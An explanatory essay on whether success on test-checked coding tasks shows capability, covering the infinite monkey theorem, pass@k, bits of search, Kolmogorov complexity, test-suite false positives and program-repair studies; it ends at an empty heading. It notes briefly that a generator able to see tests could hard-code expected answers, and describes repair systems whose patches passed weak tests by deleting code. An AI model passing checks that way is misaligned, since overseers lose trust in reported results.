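# Monkey-typing baselines and what success on verifiable coding tasks shows

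## The monkey argument and the terms it needs

The infinite monkey theorem is the result in probability theory that a typist who presses keys at random forever will, with probability one, produce any finite text, including the complete works of Shakespeare. This holds if every key is equally likely at every press and no press depends on the others. McKubre-Jordens and Wilson (2011), in *Infinity in computable probability*, illustrate the proof with a keyboard of 64 characters and the word "banana". A monkey typing six characters gets the word right with probability 1/64⁶, about 1 in 69 billion. The chance that m monkeys all miss is (1 − 1/64⁶)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero as m grows. The same reasoning applies to *Hamlet*, because a longer text makes the probability of typing it correctly smaller but never zero.

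Writers usually trace the monkeys to the French mathematician Émile Borel's article *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité* (1913), although the magazine Plus, in *outer space monkey business*, dates their first appearance to 1909. In the English version printed in Today I Found Out's *That Time Someone Actually Tested the Infinite Monkey Theorem* (2020), Borel imagines a million monkeys typing ten hours a day while "illiterate foremen" bind the sheets into volumes. After a year, the volumes match the books of the world's richest libraries. Borel was writing about statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of molecules, and he used the monkeys to illustrate something that does not happen. He thought a noticeable departure from the theory's predictions was about as unlikely as the monkeys' success.

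Nobody in Borel's story reads the pages, but in the modern version, which people apply to AI systems that write computer programs, a checker replaces the foremen and marks every page pass or fail. If random typing plus a checker is enough to solve programming problems, an AI system's success with a checker may show very little. Whether that follows depends on what a few terms mean.

### Benchmarks, tests and attempts

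A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to compare systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark HumanEval along with Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems, each of which gives the opening line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. One asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. A harder one supplies a function that scrambles a string by rotating its characters in groups of three, and asks for the function that unscrambles it.

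Every problem comes with a test suite, which runs the candidate function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a candidate must pass all of them. The tests check only behavior, so the candidate's text need not resemble a model answer. A monkey can therefore succeed by typing any working version of an unscrambling function, whereas to produce *Hamlet* it must type one specific text.

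In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether an attempt passes or fails. Oracles differ in strength. *TOGA* (2021), a paper on generating them automatically, describes testing tools that have no information about what the programmer intended and so count only crashes as failures. These tools find many bugs, but a function can run without crashing and still return the wrong result. An ideal oracle would pass every correct program and no others. A real test suite approximates this ideal, and an incorrect program that passes it is a false positive.

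A verifiable task is one whose proposed answers a program can check automatically. Coding with tests is the standard case. Another is mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a proof checker verifies every step. The generator is whatever proposes candidates, such as a random typist, a search program or a language model. An attempt is one complete candidate submitted to the oracle.

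It also matters who can use the oracle, and when. Held-out tests are tests that the generator could not see or query while producing its answer. Benchmarks normally hold out their tests, and *CodeForge-MA* (October 2026) still scores code on hidden unit tests by the HumanEval protocol. But when a system makes many attempts and gets credit if any of them passes, the evaluator is using the tests to select the answer. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this selection. A version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 44.5% when the model's own probabilities determined which attempt to submit, and 77.5% when the tests did.

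### What pass@k measures

That last figure is an example of pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts passes the oracle. Some authors call it coverage. Pass@1 is the single-attempt rate.

For one task, let p be the probability that a single attempt passes. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

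pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The largest version of Codex, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a p of 0.9 on the list problem above and 0.005 on the unscrambling problem. By the formula, it has about a 39% chance of solving the unscrambling problem at least once in a hundred attempts, though the extra attempts don't make it any better at the problem.

For a whole benchmark one has to apply the formula task by task and then average. The order matters. Take two tasks, one that a model always solves and one that it never solves. Its average p is 0.5, and putting 0.5 into the formula with k = 10 gives 99.9%, but the model will solve one task of the two however often it tries. There is a further wrinkle in that nobody knows p exactly. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per task, counted the number c that passed, and computed

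1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of k-sized groups of samples with no success in them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked case: if 50 samples of 200 pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94.

For any p above zero, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ approaches 1 as k grows. With p = 1/64⁶, this is the same as the earlier banana calculation. The infinite monkey theorem is the case of pass@k where the generator is extremely poor and k has no limit.

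### The argument in five steps

The case against reading much into AI's coding successes runs like this:

1. A random typist has a nonzero chance of typing any given finite program.
2. The oracle passes a correct program when one turns up.
3. So random typing plus the oracle eventually solves every verifiable task that has a solution.
4. So success on such a task does not separate a capable generator from a blind one.
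5. So reported AI successes on such tasks mean little.

Step 1 is mathematics, provided that the keyboard has every character the program uses and there is a rule for when an attempt ends. If one of the K keys means "stop", the typist produces a given program of L characters with probability 1/Kᴸ⁺¹, which is tiny but positive. Given steps 1 and 2, step 3 is also mathematics, since it is the limit of the formula above. "Eventually" in step 3 means with probability one and with no bound on the number of attempts.

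Step 2 is true by definition for an ideal oracle, but it is an empirical claim for any actual test suite. The argument also omits a necessary claim, that the oracle rejects wrong programs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* describes a problem with language models that keep trying until the tests pass, which also applies to random typing. More tries do not lower the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer, so false positives limit the method's accuracy however many tries are made. With a real test suite, step 3 should therefore be limited to the claim that random typing will eventually produce something that passes.

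Step 4 is an inference, and it looks like the weak point. Steps 1 to 3 describe what happens with unlimited attempts, but every reported success took a specific number of attempts. At a fixed k, generators with different p have different chances of success, and a uniform typist's chance is negligible for all but the shortest programs. Chen and colleagues gave several models one attempt at each HumanEval problem and used the same tests for all of them. Success on this verifiable task separated the models quite well. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems, the open model GPT-J solved 11.4%, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-3 solved none.

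A narrower version of step 4 still holds. If a blind generator would almost certainly succeed in the same number of attempts, then success hardly helps distinguish the system being tested from a blind generator. Readers can't rule this out if someone announces a success without giving the number of attempts.

Step 5 needs a further premise, that the reported successes are of this uninformative kind. Its phrase "means little" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the program is worth little or that the success is poor evidence about the generator. Literary versions of the puzzle raise the question of worth. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood held in 1938 that art cannot come about by accident, even if an accidental text matches an intentional one letter for letter (recalled in Kontoyiannis, 2025, *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*). Hardly anyone would say the same of an unscrambling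 function, because one that unscrambles every string correctly does so whoever or whatever typed it. The interesting reading of step 5 is therefore the one about the generator.

### Who uses the image

Few people who bring up monkeys in connection with AI want to argue all the way to step 5. The Substack writer mpreston, in an essay about a thousand monkeys with a compiler (the program that translates code into a form a machine can run), uses them to explain why AI has advanced faster in software than in marketing or contract disputes. mpreston argues that the monkeys failed because nobody read their pages. A compiler or a test suite checks the output, and so "converts brute force from noise into search". mpreston calls this kind of checker an oracle and proposes the Oracle Principle, which holds that the stronger the oracle in a field, the faster and more autonomously AI progresses there.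 The essay leans towards step 4 in places, such as where it attributes the apparent genius of such systems to selection pressure, but it mainly uses the oracle to explain real progress.

Two things in the essay seem too quick. It compares the process to evolution and has the system "climb", but a bare pass or fail gives nothing to climb. It only lets one throw failures away, and the next attempt is no better informed than the last, unless the oracle also gives partial credit or an error message that the generator can use. The essay's example of keeping one good candidate out of a thousand also presupposes a generator whose p is somewhere near one in a thousand. A uniform typist is nowhere near that, with or without a compiler. (The essay also treats passing the tests as the ground truth, which the gap between "does not crash" and "does what the programmer meant" makes hard to accept.)

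Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), at Stanford, Oxford and Google DeepMind, titled their paper *Large Language Monkeys* because they let language models make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem and found that coverage kept rising. A heading in *Monkey Business*, the post that accompanied their data, reads "LLMs are smart monkeys at keyboards". They were recommending the method, and their comparison depends heavily on the word "smart".

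Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) put the monkey to nearly the opposite use in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. To test whether models had memorized particular books, they gave a model 50 tokens from a book (a token is a word or piece of a word) and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted only passages with a probability of at least 0.1%, because a match with a probability very close to zero could be a case of "a monkey at the typewriter". For comparison, a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 about 0.5% of the time. The monkey here stands for the explanation that a match is due to chance, and Step 4 leaves out the possibility that a measured probability can be grounds to reject that explanation.

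### Three things people call random

"Monkey-typing baseline" is an informal phrase, not the name of a standard test. It is useful when it means the success rate that a generator with no information about the task would reach with the same oracle and number of attempts as the system being evaluated. In discussions of AI, though, the monkey stands for at least three different generators.

The original monkey argument assumes uniform typing. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, Woodcock and Falletta assume a keyboard with K keys, each equally likely at each press, and presses that are independent of one another. Real monkeys do not type this way. When researchers left a keyboard with six macaques at an English zoo, the macaques produced five pages consisting almost entirely of the letter S, as Scientific American's *The Mathematical Case for Monkeys Producing Shakespeare*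 recounts. A uniform typist has no information about the task or the language it is typing in.

Guessing from a list of likely answers is a different procedure. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) suspected that language models do well with many attempts partly because a few common answers cover much of a typical benchmark. Their baseline ignores the question and tries answers in order of how common they are in the training set. They found that it beat repeated sampling from some language models on mathematical reasoning and factual knowledge. This procedure is enumeration, which means trying candidates in a fixed order without repeats, and it need not involve randomness. If the right answer is on a list of m entries, enumeration is certain to find it within m attempts. Independent random draws from the same list would find it within m attempts only about 63% of the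 time when m is large.

This is the closest thing to a published monkey baseline, and it seriously challenges some reported results. It does not transfer easily to code, because the answer to a mathematics question is often a small number that many other questions share, while the answer to a coding task is a whole program that other tasks seldom share.

Sampling from a trained model involves another kind of randomness. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the task description and everything it has written so far, and a random draw using those probabilities picks one. Repeated sampling means drawing many independent answers to the same task in this way. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. For one mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best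 for a hundred. Higher temperatures help with many attempts because the samples are more varied and only one has to pass.

Kontoyiannis's "educated monkey" falls between the uniform typist and the trained model. It types at random but produces only statistically typical English, and it has no information about the target phrase. That restriction alone cuts the average wait for "To be or not to be" from about 4 × 10¹⁷ years to three hours. A trained model has the same advantage and is also given the task description.

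The word "random" changes meaning partway through the argument. Steps 1 to 3 are about uniform typing, while the AI results in step 5 mostly come from sampling a trained model. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ covers both if the attempts are independent, but p can differ enormously between them. For uniform typing to produce one particular program, p depends only on the number of keys and the length of the program.

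## How many attempts random typing takes

Steps 1 and 3 of the argument hold for any p above zero, so they leave open whether the wait is an afternoon or a billion years. The average wait follows from a short piece of algebra. Let E be the expected number of attempts up to and including the first pass. The typist always makes one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and after a failure the typist is back at the start, with E more attempts to come on average. So

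E = 1 + (1 − p)E

and solving for E gives 1/p. If one string in a million passes, random typing takes a million attempts on average.

Individual runs vary a lot around that average. For small p, the pass@k formula is very close to 1 − e⁻ᵏᵖ, which gives a 63% chance of success within 1/p attempts. Half of all runs succeed within 0.69/p attempts, and one in twenty needs more than 3/p. When k is far below 1/p, the chance is about k × p, so a typist with a thousandth of the expected number of attempts has roughly a one in a thousand chance of success.

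In *'To be, or not to be, that is the Question'* (de Moraes Silva, 2024), a Python script typed random five-character strings until one read "To be". Ten runs took 345 million attempts on average, ranging from 43 million to 1.16 billion. The script chose among 52 letters and a space, so the expected number of attempts, 1/p, was 53⁵, or about 418 million. An average of 345 million is within normal variation for ten runs. The paper also projects that the whole line would take 2.7 × 10⁶⁹ attempts, but the script could never type it, because its alphabet has no comma and p is therefore zero.

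A random typist also wastes attempts by repeating strings. Enumeration tries each candidate only once, but this makes the search at most about twice as fast on average. If exactly one of N candidates passes and it is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, enumeration finds it after (N + 1)/2 attempts on average, while random typing takes N. If M candidates pass, the averages are (N + 1)/(M + 1) for enumeration and N/M for random typing, and the gap closes as M grows.

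### Bits of search

These numbers soon become hard to compare, so it helps to use logarithms. The bits of search for a task are the base-2 logarithm of the expected number of attempts until one passes, or log₂(1/p). Information theorists call log(1/p) the "surprise" or self-information of an event with probability p (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). Each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts, and never repeating a candidate reduces the search by at most one bit.

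A standard American keyboard can type 95 different characters, counting capitals, punctuation and the space. Each character that a uniform typist has to get right adds log₂ 95, or about 6.6, bits to the search. A machine that tests a billion candidates a second can test about 2⁵⁵ in a year, which is equivalent to 55 bits. Making it a thousand times faster adds only ten bits, enough for one and a half more characters.

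A billion tests a second is a generous assumption. The "To be" script made about 315,000 attempts a second, and it only compared two short strings, whereas a test oracle has to run a program. Some random programs also run forever, and no general method can identify them in advance (Alan Turing's halting problem). The oracle therefore needs a time limit, and every program that hits the limit slows the search down.

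### One small function, typed three ways

One simple task is to write a function that reports whether a whole number n is even. If the opening line is supplied, as it is in HumanEval, the typist has to write only the body. In Python the obvious body is `return n%2==0`, where n%2 is the remainder when n is divided by 2 and == checks whether two values are equal. This is 13 characters long, including the space. There are 95¹³ strings of that length, or about 5.1 × 10²⁵, so at a billion tests a second the expected wait for this string is 1.6 billion years. The typist doesn't need to know the length in advance, since trying every shorter string first would add only about 1% to the wait.

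But the 10-character `return~n%2` also works. In Python ~n means −n − 1, which is odd exactly when n is even, so the remainder is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. Python treats 1 as equal to True and 0 as equal to False, so the function passes a test that compares answers with ==, though it would fail a stricter test that required the value True itself. Few programmers would write this, but it cuts the typist's expected wait to about 1,900 years. The task is almost a million times easier than the earlier figure of 1.6 billion years suggested, because that was the wait for one particular text.

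The third way is to change the keyboard. The word "return" is supplied, and the typist has 20 keys that each produce a whole token, such as n, a small number, an arithmetic sign or a comparison. The expression n%2==0 is then five tokens long, because == is a single key. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five tokens. A machine running a billion tests a second could try them all in about three thousandths of a second. At the speed of the "To be" script, it would take ten seconds.

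| What the typist must produce | Keys | Expected attempts | Bits of search | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return n%2==0` (13 characters) | 95 | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 85.4 | 1.6 billion years |
| `return~n%2` (10 characters) | 95 | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ | 65.7 | 1,900 years |
| `n%2==0` (5 tokens) | 20 | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 21.6 | 0.003 seconds |

The last row needs 64 fewer bits of search than the first because of choices the keyboard's designer made. Supplying "return" and the space after it saves 46 bits, and the other 18 come from making == one key and leaving out most of the alphabet. The designer could leave out so much because they already knew roughly what a solution looks like. Someone without that knowledge would want more keys. With 1,000 tokens to choose from, the same five-token search has 10¹⁵ candidates and takes about twelve days. Longer programs make the search impractical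 again even on the small keyboard, since each further token multiplies the candidates by 20. The expected wait for a 20-token program is 3.3 billion years.

A problem that is hard for a language model can be easy for a blind search with the right vocabulary. The largest Codex solved HumanEval's unscrambling problem about once in 200 attempts. Three rotations of a three-character group put every character back where it began, so applying the supplied scrambling function twice undoes one scrambling. The solution can be written as seven tokens: the function's name, an opening bracket, the name again, another opening bracket, the variable and two closing brackets. On a 20-key keyboard that has the function's name as one key, random typing takes 1.28 billion attempts to find them, or about 1.3 seconds at a billion tests a second. Typed character by character, with "return" in front and the 13-character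 function name written out twice, the same solution would take about 250 bits of search, compared with 30 bits on the token keyboard and fewer than 8 for Codex.

The token search needed several million times as many attempts as Codex, but it might well have finished sooner. A claim that random search would have solved a task is therefore hard to assess without knowing which pieces the search was combining and how many attempts it had.

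These estimates assume that the oracle reports only pass or fail. If it confirmed each correct character separately, the 13-character body would take only about 13 × 95 = 1,235 keystrokes. The biologist Richard Dawkins used a similar scheme to illustrate natural selection. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) compares it with ordinary random typing to show how search time can grow linearly with the length of the text instead of exponentially. A test suite doesn't confirm individual characters, but search programs that exploit a problem's structure can recover some of the advantage.

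### The objection that many programs pass

The calculation for `return n%2==0` treated one text as the target, but a test suite accepts any program with the right behavior, and there may be a great many of them. If M of the N possible strings pass, then p is M/N, and a large M could greatly reduce the expected number of attempts.

The objection is correct, and counting even some of these programs for the even-number function greatly shortens the wait. Python ignores everything after a # on a line, so `return~n%2#` followed by any two characters is a working 13-character body, which gives 95² = 9,025 programs. Replacing `~n%2` with `~n&1`, which picks out the last binary digit of `~n`, gives another 9,025. With these 18,050 programs counted, a typist producing 13-character strings would wait at most 90,000 years for a pass, compared with 1.6 billion years for the obvious body alone. The 90,000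 years is an upper bound because other variants, such as bodies with extra spaces, also pass.

Yet there are so many long solutions because a short one exists. Each of the 18,050 is a ten-character program followed by a # and two characters that can be anything, so the typist has to get only 11 characters right. A typist who produced ten-character strings from the start would do better still, at about 950 years with both short versions counted.

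This holds for more than comments in Python. Up to a constant factor, a theorem about random programs rules out tasks that have a huge number of long solutions that are really different from one another but no short solution.

### The monkey at a computer

The theorem belongs to algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. According to Bédard, Solomonoff's idea was to seat the monkey at a computer instead of a typewriter. The computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, and the output is what counts.

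Zenil (2013), in *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation*, illustrates the difference with the digits of π. A monkey at a typewriter with 50 keys has a 1/50²⁴⁰⁰ chance of typing the first 2,400 digits. But a 158-character C program can print those digits, so a monkey whose typing is run as C code has a chance of around 1/50¹⁵⁸. This reduces the search from about 13,500 bits to about 890, but the task is still hopeless because 890 bits means about 10²⁶⁸ attempts.

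π is also a favorable case. Its digits look patternless, but a short rule produces them all. Most strings have no such rule, and a counting argument that Zenil gives shows why. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁺¹ programs that are at least c bits shorter, and each program prints at most one string. With c = 11, fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that much shorter than itself. For all the others, a monkey at a computer has little or no advantage over one at a typewriter.

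The length of the shortest program that prints a string x and then halts is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), which *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) introduces in nearly those words. The chance that a random program prints x is a sum over all the programs that do so:

P(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ

where l is the length in bits of each program. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) pictures this as a machine that tosses a coin whenever it needs another bit of its program.

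Solomonoff's first version of the sum was infinite, for much the same reason that comments inflated the count of Python programs. If a program prints x no matter what junk follows it, there are 2ⁿ versions of it with n bits of junk. Each has 2⁻ⁿ times the original's weight, so every n adds the same amount to the total. Requiring each program to mark its own end fixes this. The machine stops reading there, so adding junk no longer makes a new program, and the chances of all outputs add up to at most 1.

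With that settled, the coding theorem is the statement

2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ ≤ P(x) ≤ c × 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. The left half is easy, because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The right half answers the objection. However many long programs print x, together they cannot raise its chance by more than a fixed factor above that of the shortest program. In terms of search, the number of bits equals the length of the shortest program, give or take a constant.

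A counting argument shows why. The key step in *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) is that if k programs of length n print x, then some program of length about n − log₂ k prints it too. There are at most 2ⁿ programs of length n, so at most 2ⁿ/k different outputs can have k programs each. We can list those outputs by running all the programs in parallel and adding an output when its kth program finishes. The position of x on the list is then enough to specify it, and that takes about n − log₂ k bits. This sketch ignores the bits needed to write down n and k, but the full proof reduces that overhead to a constant. So if a million (about 2²⁰) different programs of some length pass, there must be a passing program roughly 20 bits shorter.

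The theorem is about printing a fixed string, but a coding task requires correct behavior on many inputs. Bédard proves a version for this case, in which the machine also receives auxiliary information. If that information is the test inputs and x is the list of correct answers, the chance that a random program passes the tests depends, up to the constant, on the length of the shortest program that turns those inputs into those answers. That program may not be the one the programmer had in mind, and it may be much shorter if the tests are weak.

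A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and for any two languages it differs by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. This constant hardly matters for a string of a million bits, but as Zenil points out, it can outweigh everything else for short strings. The even-number function is one such case, and the 20-key keyboard is in effect a new language in which its solution happens to be very short.

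Nobody can compute K(x) in general, either. Bédard's proof is a version of the paradox of "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that itself describes the number in fewer than twenty syllables. Suppose a program could compute K. A second program could then go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds B. It would consist of a fixed set of instructions plus the number B, which takes only about 2 log₂ B bits to write down. For a large enough B, the second program is shorter than B bits, yet it prints a string that no program that short can print.

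Writing a program that solves the task puts an upper limit on K, as `return~n%2` did for the even-number function, but there is no general method for finding a matching lower limit. Estimates of how long a monkey would take therefore tend to be too high, because they are based on the shortest solution known, and someone may find a shorter one.

Biologists have found a bias toward simple outputs similar to the one the coding theorem describes. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, simulated the evolution of shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles, with random mutations to the bit strings that encode the tiles. Of about 13 million possible 16-tile shapes, all treated as equally fit, the 17 most symmetric made up about 30% of the outcomes. Symmetric shapes need fewer instructions, so more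 of the random bit strings produce them. For systems like this, which are not general-purpose computers, the known result gives only an upper limit on an output's probability. Complex outputs must therefore be rare, but a simple output can be rare too, as Martin and colleagues note.

### A finite number of monkeys

Woodcock and Falletta put physical limits on the original story. Their keyboard has 30 keys, each chimpanzee presses one key a second for a working life of a billion seconds (a little over 30 years), and the world's population of about 200,000 chimpanzees stays constant until the heat death of the universe, which they place 10¹⁰⁰ years from now. They count keystrokes in a continuous stream, so the target can begin anywhere. This makes success slightly easier than with separate attempts, because every keystroke completes a new candidate. The expected number of keystrokes for a target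 of L characters is about 30ᴸ.

A single chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "Bananas" in its lifetime. Its chance of typing the 23-character phrase "I chimp, therefore I am" is about 1 in 10²⁵, and the chance that any chimpanzee now living will type it is about 2 in 10²⁰. The phrase is still almost certain to appear before the universe ends. The chance that the children's book *Curious George*, at around 1,800 words, will appear by then is about 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁴³, and for the complete works of Shakespeare it is about 10 to the power of minus 7.4 million.

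Woodcock and Falletta seem right to conclude that the infinite monkey theorem is misleading in a finite universe. Their claim that their result effectively contradicts the theorem seems too strong, because the same formula gives a probability of success that approaches 1 as keystrokes grow without limit and is close to 0 for any number of keystrokes far below 30ᴸ.

Their assumptions allow about 6.4 × 10¹¹² keystrokes in total, or 375 bits of search. On a 95-key keyboard, that is enough to find a particular string of about 57 characters. HumanEval's easy problem of adding 1 to every number in a list needs only 23, since `return [x+1 for x in l]` solves it. But one machine running a billion tests a second would take about 10²⁹ years to find that string. Even a short program of 200 characters needs more than 1,300 bits. Speeding up every chimpanzee to a billion keystrokes a second would increase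 the length they could find from 57 characters to only about 61.

Affordable computing budgets run out much sooner. A million machines, each testing a billion candidates a second for a century, would test about 2^81 candidates. They would have about a 6% chance of finding `return n%2==0` if it were the only string that passed, but would find `return~n%2` within hours. So random typing can solve real tasks if the shortest passing program is no more than about a dozen characters long or the designer has supplied a very small vocabulary.

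"Given enough attempts" accurately describes a limit, but it is easily mistaken for a claim about what would happen if somebody were patient. Woodcock told CNN that the statement that infinite resources would produce any text "has no relevance to our own universe", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Chimpanzees Could Never Randomly Type the Complete Works of Shakespeare*. *Infinity in computable probability* makes the logical point without any physics. If the monkeys need not type uniformly, then for any number m, however large, one can assign their chances so that success is certain by monkey m + 1, while the first m monkeys together have as small a chance as one likes. Certainty in the long run therefore implies nothing about the chance of success in the first m attempts, which has to be calculated from p.

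When 1/p is more attempts than anyone could physically make, step 3 of the monkey argument remains true but cannot serve as a rival explanation for an observed success. Suppose a system gets a thousand attempts at the even-number function and one passes. A uniform typist producing a thousand ten-character strings would have had a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of typing either of the two short solutions. Even on this trivial task, then, uniform typing is not a serious explanation for the success, unless the tests also accept wrong programs that are much easier to type by chance.

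## What a test suite can and cannot recognise

Step 2 of the monkey argument, that the oracle passes a correct program when one turns up, is certain only for an ideal oracle. A test suite runs the candidate on a finite list of inputs, so two programs that give the same outputs on that list get the same result, and some programs that pass will be wrong on untested inputs.

A wrong program can easily pass a small test suite. Suppose the suite for the even-number function tests only 2, 4 and 7. The body `return n<7` passes, because 2 and 4 are below 7 and 7 is not, but it doesn't check whether a number is even. It is ten characters long, the same as the two shortest correct bodies, `return~n%2` and `return~n&1`. It would still pass if the cutoff were 5 or 6, if the comparison were written the other way round (`return 7>n`), or if a plus sign replaced the space. These changes can be combined,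 so at least twelve wrong ten-character bodies pass, against two correct ones. A random typist who produced ten-character strings and stopped at the first pass would end up with a wrong program at least six times in seven. Adding a test on the number 3 would rule out all twelve.

A program can also store the expected outputs. `return n in(2,4)` gives the right answer on all three tests and the wrong answer for every other even number. A longer list can fit any finite test suite, so adding tests never rules out all such programs. A blind typist will rarely produce one, though. This one is six characters longer than the shortest correct body, and each further even number adds at least two more characters, or about 13 bits of search. The risk is much greater with a generator that can see the tests, because it can copy the answers.

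### More attempts need more tests

The number of false positives depends on how many wrong programs a search tries and how many tests each has to pass. Suppose that every test is a random input, drawn independently of the others, and that a certain wrong program fails such a test with probability e. (Here e is a failure rate, not the base of natural logarithms.) The program passes one test with probability 1 − e and all m tests with probability (1 − e)ᵐ. If a search tries N wrong programs, each with a failure rate of at least e, adding up their chances gives

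expected false positives ≤ N(1 − e)ᵐ

The N programs must be unrelated to the tests, because a program written to fit the tests will pass however large m is. They need not be independent of one another, since expected values add whether or not they are.

If a million wrong programs each have at least a 5% chance of failing any given test, up to about 5,900 of them will pass 100 tests on average, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.0059. With 500 tests, the chance that even one program passes them all is at most about 1 in 137,000.

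These figures are for programs that are nearly right. Most random strings aren't valid Python and fail every test, so a uniform typist would produce far fewer than 5,900 false positives in a million attempts. But it would produce even fewer correct programs. In the even-number task, only about one ten-character string in 3 × 10¹⁹ is correct, so any program that passes within a million attempts is almost certainly wrong.

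Solving the bound for m gives the number of tests a search needs. To keep the expected number of false positives at or below some small d, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/d)) / e

The same inequality appears in learning theory, where N is the number of hypotheses a learner could choose from and m is the number of examples. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) use it in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* to work out when a tester can stop running random tests. For a million programs, e = 5% and d = 0.01, it gives 369 tests. Doubling the number of programs adds only 14. Even the search for `return n%2==0`, with its 5.1 × 10²⁵ expected attempts, would need only about 1,300. More blind attempts need more tests, but only in proportion to the bits of search.

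Random tests will usually miss an error that appears only on rare inputs, because the program's failure rate, e, is tiny. Walkinshaw and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. If each side is a random whole number from 1 to 100, all three are equal in only one test in 10,000 on average. A program that mishandles only equilateral triangles would therefore pass 500 random tests about 95% of the time. A programmer who thought of the case could catch the error with a single test.

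### Program repair before language models

Automated program repair provides evidence from real software. A repair system starts with a buggy program that fails at least one test, tries many small changes, called patches, and accepts one if all the tests pass. GenProg, a prominent early system, used genetic programming, so candidates that passed more tests were more likely to be used to create new ones. In 2014 Qi, Mao and colleagues built RSRepair, which searches at random instead, and compared the two on 24 real bugs in seven programs. Random search needed fewer patch trials and fewer test runs on 23 of the 24. They recommended comparing any proposed optimization technique for repair with random search, which is close to asking for a monkey-typing baseline.

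The comparison measured how fast each system reached a passing patch. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined whether the patches from GenProg, RSRepair and a third system, AE, were correct. Some of the acceptance tests checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal that nothing went wrong, and ignored its output. When the team compared the outputs with the expected ones, many of the reported fixes no longer passed, and nearly all of those that still passed were wrong.

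| System | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a patch that gives the expected test outputs | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | (new system) | 27 | 3 |

The team's own system, Kali, can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block of code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. The team built it after noticing that 104 of GenProg's 110 passing patches were equivalent to a single deletion of this kind. Deleting code often gets a program through its tests because the failing test may exercise a feature that the other tests hardly touch, so nothing fails once the feature is gone.

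This is about as close as the field has come to testing the monkey argument by experiment. A procedure with no model of what the software was for did at least as well as three more elaborate systems, so passing these tests was very weak evidence that a system could repair programs. The raw totals slightly understate how well all the systems did, since 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in functionality, not bugs. When Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, it produced no patches.

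They also offer an explanation for the earlier success of random search. For most of the defects, the original program failed only one test. A candidate could therefore improve on its score only by passing every test, so the genetic search had no partial progress to guide it.

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) shows the effect of the number of attempts. Long and Rinard studied two later systems, SPR and Prophet, on the 69 real defects in the same benchmark, varying the range of patches each system could try. For 45 defects, no version of the search contained a correct patch, and for 15 of the other 24, no version contained more than one. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. For the programming language PHP, the ratio was only in the tens. Long and Rinard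 attribute the lower ratio to PHP's test suite, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program's.

Widening the search brought correct patches for more defects within reach, but the systems often found correct patches for fewer defects. One reason was that testing more candidates took more time. The other was that additional wrong patches passed the tests first and ended the search, as the bound predicts when N rises and m stays fixed.

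Better guesses about which patch to try first led to more correct repairs. In the original, narrower search, 19 defects had a correct patch available. Prophet, which ranked patches using what it had learned from human programmers' successful patches, found a correct patch before any wrong one passed the tests for 15 of those defects. SPR, which ranked patches with hand-written rules, did so for 11. Both systems used the same tests, so the difference came from information in the generator.

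### A ceiling on repeated attempts

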